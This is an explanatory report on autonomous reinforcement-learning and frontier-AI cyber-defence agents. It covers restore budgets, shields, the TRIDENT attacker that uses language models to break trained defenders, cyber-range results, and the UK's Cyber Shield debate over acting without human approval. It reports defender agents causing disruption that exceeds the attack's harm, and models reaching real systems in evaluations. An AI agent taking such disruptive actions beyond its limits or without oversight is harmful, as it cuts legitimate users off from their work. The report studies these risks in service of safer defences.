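A defender can keep its average within the 2% limit and still cause a serious outage. If it blocks all legitimate traffic for one hour and none for the next 49, it averages exactly 2%. Scoring the worst hours separately would reveal the outage. Applying the 2% limit to every hour would prevent it, since the defender could then block all legitimate traffic for at most 72 seconds per hour. But that limit would also rule out a longer block during a severe attack.

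### Restore budgets in CAGE 4

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applied constrained training to the CAGE 4 simulator. In each episode, the five defenders could together order up to 50 restores, including up to 10 without a visible alert, and make up to 20 changes to traffic blocks. Silva chose these limits as a stress test, not as recommendations for real organisations.

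Each budget had its own multiplier, and once the defenders had used up a budget, the software replaced any further action that would draw on it.

| Defender | Restores ordered per episode | Episodes over the restore limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| Trained without limits | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Trained with limits | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
| Trained with limits and extra safety components | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

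The limits cut restores by 96%, but both limited defenders scored worse than a defender that does nothing. Silva argues that a defender which always exceeds its operational limits isn't deployable, whatever its score. That is reasonable, but a defender that protects the network less well than having no defender isn't deployable either.

The limit on restores probably didn't cause the poor scores. The defender in the third row used less than a third of its allowance, and in Rice and colleagues' tests H-MARL Expert lost only 136 points per episode while ordering about 37 restores. Silva's main training runs lasted only 200 episodes, and even the defender without limits did far worse than H-MARL Expert. The experiment therefore shows that limits can keep the number of restores down, but not how well a properly trained defender could protect the network within them.

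Silva didn't test the multipliers and the cutoff separately, but the cutoff probably had most of the effect. It allows the defenders to exceed 50 restores only if several of them order one in the same step, which gives a maximum of 54. With η at 0.01, the multiplier for restores can therefore rise by at most 0.04 per batch.

The restore counts are also a poor measure of downtime. A defender that acted at random ordered 426 restores per episode. At five steps each, these would have taken 2,130 of the five agents' 2,500 combined steps. That would have left little time for the other actions it chose, so the count probably includes commands that the simulator ignored because an agent was busy.

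In a further experiment, Silva added a component that predicted whether an action would lead to a broken limit. The defenders stayed within the limit of 20 traffic-block changes in 69 of 100 episodes, but the average across all 100 was 105, so the other 31 must have averaged at least 294. The formulas suggest that this happened because the component's first check rejects any action that would leave the total above the limit. Once the total is already above it, every action fails the check, including waiting, so the check no longer discourages further changes.

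### A minimum level of availability

A limit can apply to the service itself instead of the defender's commands. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, studied a service that runs as several identical copies on different machines. It counts as available while no more than f copies are compromised or crashed. One controller on each machine decides when to restore its copy, and a central controller decides when to add another. The central controller solves

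minimise the average number of machines, subject to average availability ≥ ε

where ε is the required level. The system also allows at most k copies to be under restoration at once and needs at least 2f + 1 + k machines. To tolerate one failed copy and restore another at the same time, it needs four. The remaining copies keep answering requests, so a mistaken restore needn't interrupt anyone.

The designer can require each copy to be restored at regular intervals, even if nothing looks wrong. As the scheduled time approaches, the controller needs stronger evidence of an intrusion to restore a copy early, because the routine restore will soon remove any intruder anyway.

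Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain assumptions, the best central strategy randomly mixes two thresholds for adding a machine, each with its own multiplier, because one threshold alone might miss the availability requirement and the other might use more machines than necessary. They compute this strategy with linear programming rather than reinforcement learning. In tests with ten types of intrusion on an emulated network, they report higher availability and lower operating cost than existing intrusion-tolerant systems. The availability requirement applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a long outage.

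### Checking each action with a logic solver

Constrained training influences what a defender tends to do. A separate program can instead check each action before the defender carries it out. An early example is the design that Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, tested in a simulator. It uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. At each step:

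1. The learned policy, trained with PPO, proposes an action.
2. The solver checks whether any way of carrying it out would meet the requirements.
3. If not, the policy receives a penalty and proposes another action. Nothing has happened on the network.
4. If the action passes, the defender carries it out.
5. A second check compares the actual results with further requirements, and the policy receives another penalty if they fail.

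The simulated system resembled a smart grid with 100 or 200 devices. Detectors gave each device a risk score, but there wasn't enough energy to run them all at once. The defender chose how many detectors to run and the risk score at which it would restore a device. The solver checked in advance that expected energy use was within the limit and that each device had a minimum number of detectors. The defender always earned more reward with this check than without it.

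Only the second check applied to the loss from restoring healthy devices, and it came after the restores had happened. The system therefore worked more like a penalty than a limit for the kind of harm that matters most here.

Dutta and colleagues report that the defender defeated varied attacks in "99% cases". An attacker won by controlling at least half the devices, which happened in fewer than 1% of test runs. An attacker who held 49 of 100 devices for a while before being removed would count as defeated. The results don't include how many healthy devices the defender restored.

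### Shields before and after the agent

A shield is a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. The shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace only its unsafe choices.

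Both kinds have to look ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank holds 100 litres, and water can flow in at 2 litres per second. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve might not close in time to prevent an overflow. The shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation that the agent might be unable to prevent.

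A shield placed after the agent complicates learning. Suppose the agent proposes isolating a server and the shield substitutes a traffic limit. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the designer either to penalize the proposal or to credit it with the substitute's result. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that the agent also learn from the action that was carried out. Otherwise the agent could conclude that isolating servers does no harm.

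On a network, few useful actions are completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that calculate the risk of each action and remove any action whose risk is above a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. Its examples are small grid worlds, not computer networks.

### Lists of services that may never be blocked

The simplest shield is a list of services that the defender may never block, isolate or wipe. The software removes every action aimed at a listed service, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

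But a defender can cut off a protected service without targeting it. In CAGE 4, blocking traffic between two zones disconnects users in one from every server in the other. Wiping the server that handles logins could make a protected database unusable. So the list has to cover whatever the service depends on, and the software has to check what each action would interrupt as well as what it targets.

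Organisations may not know all their critical services in advance. Dutta and colleagues' design includes a component that learns from experience which actions to forbid. If cutting a particular connection always causes an intolerable loss, the component adds a rule against cutting it. But it needs several similar events first, so on a live network the defender would have to cause the same serious outage repeatedly before the rule was added. An organisation should therefore list the critical services it knows about beforehand and confine this kind of learning to a simulator.

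### Checking whether any safe defence exists

The calculation behind a shield can also show whether any defence could respect a given set of limits. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, applied it to a model of five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts on the gateway, and a forgotten VPN connection leads from there straight to the workstation. The defender has two limits to respect:

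- The database and the backup must never both be compromised or destroyed.
- At least three machines must be active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed.

The attacker can spread to connected machines and make at most two attempts to destroy one. The defender can inspect or isolate a machine, bring an isolated one back in a clean state, or repair a destroyed one. The two sides take turns.

The model has 150,000 possible states, and the program starts by marking the 100,000 that break a limit. It then works backwards, marking a state on the attacker's turn if any move leads to a marked state, and a state on the defender's turn if every move does. After four rounds no more states qualify, and 23,730 remain unmarked. The starting state is one of them, which proves that the defender can respect both limits against every attack the model allows.

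This calculation rules out some responses that look safe. Suppose one machine is already isolated and the attacker controls two of the other four. Isolating one of those two would leave three active machines, which is within the limit. But the attacker could then destroy the other machine it controls, leaving only two active. The shield therefore forbids the isolation while the attacker can still destroy a machine.

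Hsain and Almuhammadi also checked four variations. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other within the limits and measured the average share of clean machines.

| Version | Share of defender actions the shield permits | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 72% | 53.9% |
| Many more connections between machines | 71% | 22.7% |
| Attacker can destroy any number of machines | 46% | 47.5% |
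| Only two machines must stay active | 82% | 77.9% |
| Forgotten VPN connection removed | 73% | 80.7% |

A safe defence exists in all five versions, but in the most connected one only about one machine in five was clean on average. The proof guarantees only the stated limits, which a network can meet while in very poor condition.

The table also shows how much an availability limit can reduce protection. Lowering the minimum from three active machines to two raised the share of clean machines by 24 percentage points. Removing the forgotten connection raised it by 27 points without allowing any more disruption, so fixing the network was better than relaxing the limit.

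The model assumes that the result of every action is certain and that both sides can see the state of every machine. The defender can therefore isolate a compromised machine without first inspecting it or judging whether an alert is real. The second limit also treats all machines alike, so isolating the gateway counts as losing one machine out of five, although on a real network it could cut off every outside user.

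### Objections to hard limits

A shield's guarantee depends on how accurately it models the network. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the guarantee no longer applies once the network behaves in a way the model doesn't allow. Azure's flood protection had this kind of failure in 2024, when European routes didn't change as expected. Large models are also hard to compute. Each extra machine in Hsain and Almuhammadi's model multiplies the number of states by five, so ten machines would give about 470 million states.

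*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for uncertainty by extending shields to models that contain a range of possible behaviour and requiring the guarantee to hold throughout that range. This helps if the designer is unsure how often an attack succeeds, but not if nobody knows a connection exists. Designers can also use limits that need very little modelling, such as a cap on how many machines the defender may isolate at once.

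A shield can also forbid the only response that would work. If ransomware is spreading from a file server that the defender is never allowed to isolate, the rule keeps the server connected while the attacker encrypts everything else. *Robust Shielding* defines a "non-blocking" shield, which always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, but that action might be to do nothing.

A better shield replaces a forbidden action with a milder one. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) describes a defender for networks of connected devices. The defender may normally drop a stream of traffic, but in one recorded case, when the backlog at the network's central controller reached 41, the limits ruled that out and the defender slowed the traffic instead. The backlog fell to 39. That limit protected the controller from overload, but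 a similar rule could protect users. In the ransomware example, the defender could make the file server read-only, or a person could lift the limit.

Attackers can also exploit limits. An intruder who discovers that the defender may never isolate the backup server can hide there. The list should therefore forbid particular actions and leave others available. For example, the defender might not be allowed to isolate the backup server but could still end a suspicious login session or block the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses. Protected machines also need closer monitoring, because the defender has fewer ways to contain an intruder there.

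A fixed budget has a similar weakness. Under a rule like Silva's, an attacker could set off false alarms until the defender had used all 50 restores, and then begin the real attack. Reserving some restores for the most important machines or renewing the budget gradually would make this harder. Silva recommends a procedure for handing decisions to people when a budget runs out.

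## Learned defenders on an emulated network and against stronger attackers

A penalty or limit that works well in a simulator may work badly once false alarms become more common or the attacker changes tactics. Two experiments published in 2026 changed those conditions. A Swedish team moved defenders from a simulator to an emulated network of 37 virtual machines, and an American team, using only simulators, trained new attackers against existing defenders.

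### The Swedish cyber range

A cyber range is an emulated network built for security exercises. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used one run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They emulated the network of a fictional organisation that orders spare parts and keeps maintenance and salary records. Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

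An automated attacker started on a log server and had two hours to spread. In its guided setting, it ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chose targets more randomly.

Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down one machine or block one machine's traffic to and from other parts of the network. It had no command to reverse either action.

To cope with unfamiliar layouts, the learned defenders used a database of facts, such as which network a machine belongs to and which alerts concern it. A graph neural network like KEEP's, which can handle any number of machines, used these facts to choose actions. Its input included each machine's type and connections but not its name. The researchers trained the defenders for 2 million steps in a simulator, varying the layout, the attacker and its starting point. In the evaluation, they removed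 up to three of the 37 machines at random. This made no significant difference, but it was a mild test because so few machines were removed.

One version of the defender learned from perfect alerts, and the other learned from alerts with a 1% rate of false alarms and a 1% rate of missed attacks for each kind of attack step.

### What it costs to shut down a workstation

An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost of each step is

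cost = Σ(C + I) for compromised machines + ΣA for machines shut down + Σ(A ÷ 2) for machines with blocked traffic

In principle, C is the penalty when an attacker reads a machine's data, and I is the penalty when an attacker alters it. The automated attacker did neither, so the researchers applied both penalties from the moment it could run commands with elevated privileges.

A workstation has ratings of C = 2, I = 5 and A = 5. Suppose an alert about one appears after 10 minutes, when about 220 steps remain. If the alert is real, the attacker will take over the workstation five minutes later and keep it until the end. If either defensive action would keep the attacker out, the costs are:

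| Response | Alert is real | Alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 210 × 7 = 1,470 | 0 |
| Block outside traffic | 220 × 2.5 = 550 | 550 |
| Shut the machine down | 220 × 5 = 1,100 | 1,100 |

Blocking traffic is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 37%, and shutting down a machine only if it is above 75%. Blocking loses fewer points, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is already in the same part of the network. Shutting down the file server loses 4 points per step, the same as a compromise, so it can at best break even unless it also protects other machines.

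These ratings differ between machines, but the formula applies a penalty for a disconnected machine whether or not anyone needs it. The simulated users generate realistic activity, but unlike in CAGE 4, their failed tasks don't affect the score.

### Doing nothing often cost less

The table shows average costs with simulated users present. Nyberg and colleagues also asked five people experienced in log analysis to do the defender's job, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one.

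| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule: act on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned from perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned from imperfect alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
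| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The defender that learned from perfect alerts limited the attack the most but performed worst overall. It caused about as much disruption as shutting down ten of the 16 workstations for the full two hours. Both this defender and the fixed rule did worse overall than doing nothing, against both attackers and with or without simulated users.

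Training with imperfect alerts cut the disruption by more than half. Against the exploratory attacker, the defender trained this way led to less total harm than doing nothing, but against the guided attacker it led to about twice as much. Even the better result is uncertain, because the defender's results varied widely and each combination of defender and conditions was tested in only about eight episodes. The human defenders did far better against the exploratory attacker, with less attack damage and about a fifth of the disruption.

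Nyberg and colleagues don't count needless shutdowns, but their tests without simulated users give an idea of the number. Against the guided attacker, adding users raised the better learned defender's disruption cost from 1,541 to 4,157. With no defense, the disruption cost was about the same with or without users, so most of the extra 2,616 points must come from responses to false alarms. The increase is nearly as large as the harm the attacker did to the undefended network.

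The result depends on how heavily intrusion is weighted relative to disruption. For this defender to break even against the guided attacker, attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much with users present, and 1.25 times as much without them.

### Where the simulator and the network differed

The evaluation doesn't give the defenders' scores in the simulator, so it can't show how much performance they lost in the move. It does identify several differences that probably hurt them:

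- False alarms were more common. For each kind of attack step, the average chance of a false alarm was 3.3% per time step with users present, compared with 1% or none in training.
- In the simulator, the defender could shut the attacker out completely. On the cyber range, someone had mistakenly left the monitoring software off the machine where the attack began, so the defender could neither see nor isolate it.
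- An error in translating the alerts meant that one kind of attack step never appeared in the defender's observations.
- Commands sometimes failed because the monitoring software's queues were full. The defender assumed they had worked, and the formula charged for them anyway.

Hammar and Stadler's policies, trained on alert counts from the emulated network, lost little performance when moved from simulation to that network. To limit such losses, Nyberg and colleagues similarly suggest training first in the simulator and then continuing with data from the real network.

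Building the emulated network also exposed a side effect that a simple simulator would probably miss. In an early version, blocking a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. The researchers changed the action to leave the connection for alerts open.

### Trident

Researchers usually evaluate defenders against attackers that follow fixed rules. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to analyze records of earlier attacks, plan a strategy and turn it into a program. The program attacks a trained defender in a simulator, and reinforcement learning improves the planning model using a reward based on how far the attack gets.

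The researchers trained a separate attacker against each of four CAGE 4 defenders. The table gives the points each defender lost per episode.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Trident | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | 202 | 2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | 133 | 850 | 541% |
| Another version of H-MARL | 941 | 2,242 | 138% |
| Separately trained PPO agents | 171 | 1,717 | 903% |

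On average, losses rose by 628%, to about seven times their previous level. Percentages exaggerate the damage to defenders that started with small losses. The other version of H-MARL had the smallest percentage increase but the worst final score. In Cyberwheel, Trident reduced a fifth defender's reward from 4,575 points to 36.

A more conventional attacker, trained by PPO to choose each action separately, raised the CAGE 4 losses by only 36% on average, despite more than three times as much training. Hand-written attackers can also fail to expose defenders' weaknesses. Rice and colleagues tested KEEP against eight hand-written attackers from Trident's collection. Seven did less damage than the standard attacker, and the eighth did only slightly more.

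Trident had an advantage that an outsider would rarely have, because each attacker had practised for about 2,400 episodes against an unchanging copy of its target by the time the researchers measured the CAGE 4 results. Practising that much on one organisation's live network would set off many alarms. It would be easier if a company sold the same trained defender to many customers, because an attacker could buy a copy to practise against.

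### How much of the loss the defenders caused

Masukawa and colleagues don't separate attack damage from disruption by the defenders. In CAGE 4, they report a strong negative correlation (−0.87 to −0.94) between the attacker's score for successful steps and the defender's reward. This suggests that the attacks caused most of the loss. But a more successful attack may also provoke more restores and blocks, which would produce a similar correlation.

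The penalty for restores can't explain most of KEEP's result. Five agents that did nothing but restore machines for 500 steps would complete 500 restores and lose 500 points in penalties, whereas KEEP's loss rose by 1,881.

Rice and colleagues' service-disrupting attacker raised the losses of KEEP and H-MARL Expert about sixfold, but the number of restores per episode changed little, from about 77 to 74 for KEEP and from about 37 to 41 for H-MARL Expert. The extra loss clearly didn't come from restoring more machines.

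Neither study divides the penalties for users' failed work between the attacker and the defenders, so the defenders' full share under Trident remains unknown.

### Provoking a defender into blocking legitimate users

An old worry about automatic responses is that an attacker may be able to do damage by triggering them, without breaking in. If a system locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone can lock out a colleague by entering wrong passwords for that colleague's account. If a firewall blocks every address that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker who forges a customer's address may get that customer blocked.

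A learned defender could have the same weakness, because its policy responds to alerts and an attacker can cause alerts deliberately. If false alarms led a defender to block all 16 workstations after 10 minutes, the blocking would add 8,800 points on the cyber range's cost scale, about three times the damage the guided attacker did to the undefended network.

Something close to this happened by accident in the cyber range. The exploratory attacker scanned the workstations and tried to connect to them, which raised alerts even when it couldn't take them over. The defender had no access to the machine the scans came from, so it could do little but block the workstations' connections and take the penalty for the disruption. Nyberg and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why adding simulated users made less difference against the exploratory attacker. In Du and Kiekintveld's tests, a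 cautious attacker who probed and withdrew also caused needless isolations and reboots.

None of these attackers was trying to provoke a response. Trident's reward counts only the attacker's own progress, so it had no reason to try either. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, come closer by letting the attacker in CAGE 2 flood services, partly to misdirect the defender. But CAGE 2's standard attacker reward leaves out the defender's penalty for restoring machines, so an attacker trained on it gains nothing directly from a needless restore. A proper test would reward the attacker for all the legitimate work the defender interrupts.

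### Testing under changed conditions

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, published from 2018 to 2025, and looked for 11 common mistakes. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Thirty-six papers didn't fully account for conditions that change over time, most often because other actors, such as attackers, behaved in a fixed way. In 27, the test environment was at least partly too simple. Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, such as those in CAGE 4. Its figures therefore describe the wider field better than they describe learned defenders.

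The review's own experiments in MiniCAGE are more directly relevant. Each defender trained against one of two attackers, or a mixture of them, and was then tested against both. The table shows the average points lost.

| Training attacker | Tested against the direct attacker | Tested against the attacker that explores everything |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.0 | 104.1 |
| Explores everything | 79.0 | 61.0 |
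| Mixture of both | 40.2 | 79.2 |

Training against a mixture of the two attackers protected the defender from the worst results, but made it weaker against each attacker than a defender trained against that attacker alone. When the test also mixed the two attackers, the defender trained on the mixture lost 60.2 points, hardly better than the 61.4 lost by the defender trained only against the direct attacker.

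A defender trained to move before the attacker lost 17.2 points when it moved first and 72.7 when the attacker did. Attackers and defenders on a real network don't take turns, so a result that depends this heavily on turn order is weak evidence of how the defender would perform there.

McFadden and colleagues recommend testing in the most realistic environment available and against attackers that the defender hasn't faced before. They also advise training at least five copies of each defender, and preferably 20 or more, because a single copy may be unusually good or bad. The cyber range experiments give another reason to include a defender that does nothing in the tests. At one stage a fault had crippled the automated attacker, and the researchers credited their defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they saw how well the defender that did nothing performed.

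### Adapting to an unfamiliar attack

Retraining can help a defender handle new kinds of attack. Potteiger and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a stealthier way into machines, in addition to flooding. Routine monitoring detected the stealthier method 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained attackers to use the new abilities, then retrained the defenders against those attackers. The retrained defenders did better against the new attacks and still coped with the original ones. But someone has to know about a new ability and add it to the simulator before defenders can be retrained this way.

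Other defenders switch between trained policies when the attacker's behaviour changes. Potteiger and colleagues describe two earlier systems of this kind for CAGE 2, from 2024 and 2025. Switching works if one of the policies suits the new attack. If none does, the defender would need to recognise that and fall back on something safer, such as taking only mild actions or asking a person.

Some mismatches are easy to detect before a defender can act. Nyberg and colleagues ran the network with no attacker and no defender, and measured a false alarm rate more than three times the one used in training. An organisation could make a similar comparison by letting a defender observe ordinary traffic and recording every machine it would have shut down.

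## Who may act without approval: the UK's Cyber Shield and official guidance

Requiring a person's approval protects users from a mistaken response, but it also gives the attacker more time to act. The British government has to weigh these risks because it plans to have AI agents defend public bodies and essential services. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the government has begun testing frontier AI models in its own cyber defence, but the debate over letting agents act without approval still rests mainly on plans, official advice and opinion.

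### What the Cyber Shield is meant to do

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, set out its plan for the Cyber Shield on 7 July 2026. "Red" agents would search systems for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) lists the six functions that the NCSC considers necessary:

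- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to running systems
- agents in different organisations that can cooperate securely
- automatic discovery and repair of vulnerabilities
- shared information for detecting and containing intruders
- automated scans of important British internet addresses
- rapid national countermeasures, such as blocking known malicious domains

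The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already happens in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The Cyber Shield's agents would first find vulnerabilities and threats, and later fix them. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* places detecting and containing breaches further in the future, so intrusion response is one of the less developed parts of the plan. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ's director spoke in May of a capability that would be operational within five years, but the July plan has no timetable.

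The Cyber Shield would use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the NCSC has invited the companies that make them to take part. The scores of policies trained in simulators, such as KEEP and H-MARL, are therefore a poor guide to how its agents would behave. Because CAGE 4's penalty for restoring machines affects only models trained there, the agents' owners would have to keep disruption low mainly through instructions, permissions and hard limits.

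The agents are supposed to work under the control of the organisations whose systems they defend, which would authorise them to make changes in real time. But in Computer Weekly's account, agents could also run national operations on behalf of the UK, within limits set by system owners, government bodies or regulators. It is unclear from the accounts who could stop a national block that cut one hospital off from a supplier.

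Specialists quoted in the trade press welcomed the plan but doubted that organisations were ready for it. Michael Adjei of Illumio thinks old equipment and slow patching will keep defence from running at machine speed, and that AI could amplify existing weaknesses. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says most victims fail at basics such as passwords and configuration. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) argues that these problems already have solutions, while the Cyber Shield is meant for future threats that don't. The critics all work for companies that sell security products or services, and none of those quoted mentions the risk that a defending agent might interrupt legitimate work. Their complaints are still relevant to that risk, because an agent can't weigh the harm of isolating an old server if nobody has recorded that the payroll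 runs on it.

### The case for acting first

The NCSC argues that AI has cut some of an attacker's work from weeks to minutes, leaving less time to detect and contain an intrusion (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). As of July, it had not seen fully autonomous attacks that covered a whole intrusion on real systems. Over the summer, however, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had followed by September. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, calls the progress of frontier models unrelenting.

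The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 human attackers took an average of 29 minutes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more privileged account. The fastest took 27 seconds. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out that the entire response has to fit into that time. In many organisations, the security team reviews the alert and declares an incident, but other departments then have to discuss the response, and the whole process can take days. Faster detection doesn't help much if that discussion stays slow.

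Many of those who stress speed have something to sell. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, and the AI companies that the NCSC wants as partners could gain a large customer. MalwareTech dismisses "machine speed" as marketing, because attacks were getting faster before generative AI was widely available. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes.

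But MalwareTech also supports automatic response, using ordinary rules that most security software already includes. When an alert is rarely wrong, such as one for copying passwords out of a computer's memory, the software should immediately isolate the machine and lock the account, because staff can reconnect a laptop later but can't undo ransomware across a whole network. This is a good argument for isolating one person's laptop on a reliable alert, but a weaker one for isolating a server that hundreds of people use, or for acting on alerts from a detector like the one in the first worked example, where only 9% of alerts came from real attacks.

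### The NCSC's case for restraint

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued for restraint in the agency's post *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. According to Martin's account of the post, defenders often lack such a signal. Designers of reward functions have the same problem, because a quiet network may mean that the defence worked or that nobody has noticed the intruder.

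Mistakes also have different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed attack may achieve nothing, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can take down remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that some company boards would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a defensive mistake that does the same.

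The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had discussed the same risk in a joint post in spring 2026, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The post names automated mitigation and response as one of three ways AI could help defenders. According to anonymous notes on the post in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, some organisations are exploring ways to block traffic, quarantine programs and revoke access with no human involved. The notes describe the main risk as a wrong response that does more harm than the attack, through lost service, lost data or failed operations.

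The NCSC also advises caution with AI agents in general. In joint guidance, it and partner agencies abroad tell organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to a blog reposted by New Business. Few disruptive actions on important machines would count as low-risk. Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, quotes a stricter test, under which an agent isn't ready if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

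Chismon's post gives organisations five things to consider before they automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Applied to three defensive actions, they might look like this:

| | Isolate one laptop | Block a domain nationally | Wipe a payroll server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One person | Everyone who uses the domain | All employees |
| Impact | No network access | A website or service becomes unreachable | Payroll stops |
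| Criticality | Usually low | Depends on the domain | High near payday |
| Predictability | High | Low, because unknown services may rely on it | Moderate |
| Reversibility | Reconnect in seconds | Fairly quick | Recent data may be gone |

The national block is the most awkward case. It is easy to reverse and appears in the Cyber Shield plan as an example of what to automate, but one wrong entry could affect the whole country at once. A staged rollout would reduce that risk.

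Chismon recommends starting with uses such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, though he doesn't reject automatic defence. He describes making autonomous defensive actions safe enough as an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it as part of the Cyber Shield.

### One incident under four arrangements

Suppose that at 10:00 an alert suggests someone is stealing passwords from an accounts clerk's workstation. If the alert is real, the attacker will reach the file server at 10:12, setting off a second alert, and start encrypting files there at 10:40. Staff take 20 minutes to review each alert, and isolating a machine takes effect immediately. An organisation could give its defender any of these permissions:

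- Approval for each action: the defender recommends an action and waits for a person to agree.
- Automatic action with a veto: the defender announces an action and carries it out after five minutes unless someone objects.
- Approval only for serious actions: the defender isolates ordinary workstations at once, but needs approval to isolate a server or wipe any machine.
- Expiring blocks: the defender isolates the workstation at once for 30 minutes, and staff can end or extend the isolation.

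| Arrangement | If the alert is real | If the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | Attacker controls the file server from 10:12 to 10:32 | Nobody loses access |
| Automatic action with a veto | Contained at 10:05 | Clerk offline for 15 minutes |
| Approval only for serious actions | Contained at 10:00 | Clerk offline for 20 minutes |
| Expiring blocks | Contained at 10:00, if staff extend the block | Clerk offline for 20 minutes, or 30 if nobody reviews the alert |

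If each action needs approval, the defender still prevents the encryption with eight minutes to spare, but the attacker has 20 minutes to copy files. Preventing that copying would justify many false alarms, even if each took up 20 minutes of a clerk's time.

The veto does not help in this example, because staff have five minutes to make a judgement that takes 20. A useful waiting period has to be longer than the review and shorter than the time the attacker needs for the next step. No waiting period meets both conditions when the review takes 20 minutes and the attacker needs 12. The delay only helps the attacker, and the organisation would do better to act at once and let staff reverse the action.

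Requiring approval only for serious actions works well if the organisation defines "serious" sensibly. If it counts anything that could interrupt anyone, the defender has to ask before isolating the clerk's workstation, and the result is the same as in the first row. The number of people affected is a better criterion. If 400 people use the file server, mistakenly isolating it for 20 minutes wastes about 133 hours of working time, compared with 20 minutes for the clerk's workstation.

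Expiring blocks need to last longer than the review. If staff took an hour instead of 20 minutes, the workstation would reconnect at 10:30 with the attacker still on it, and the attacker could reach the server by about 10:42. An attacker who knew the time limit could wait for the block to expire. The defender could reduce this risk by first restoring only part of the connection, such as email but not server access. Expiry is most useful against forgotten blocks, like the emergency rules that GitHub left in place, because someone has to give a reason to keep a block.

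If the attacker moved three times as fast, it would reach the server at 10:04 and start encrypting just after 10:13. The veto arrangement would isolate the workstation a minute too late, and approval to isolate the server would arrive at 10:24, after encryption had begun. The organisation could let the defender automatically make the server read-only for 30 minutes. People could still open their files but not save changes, and the attacker could copy files but not encrypt them. For most organisations, a combination like this is probably better than one rule for every action.

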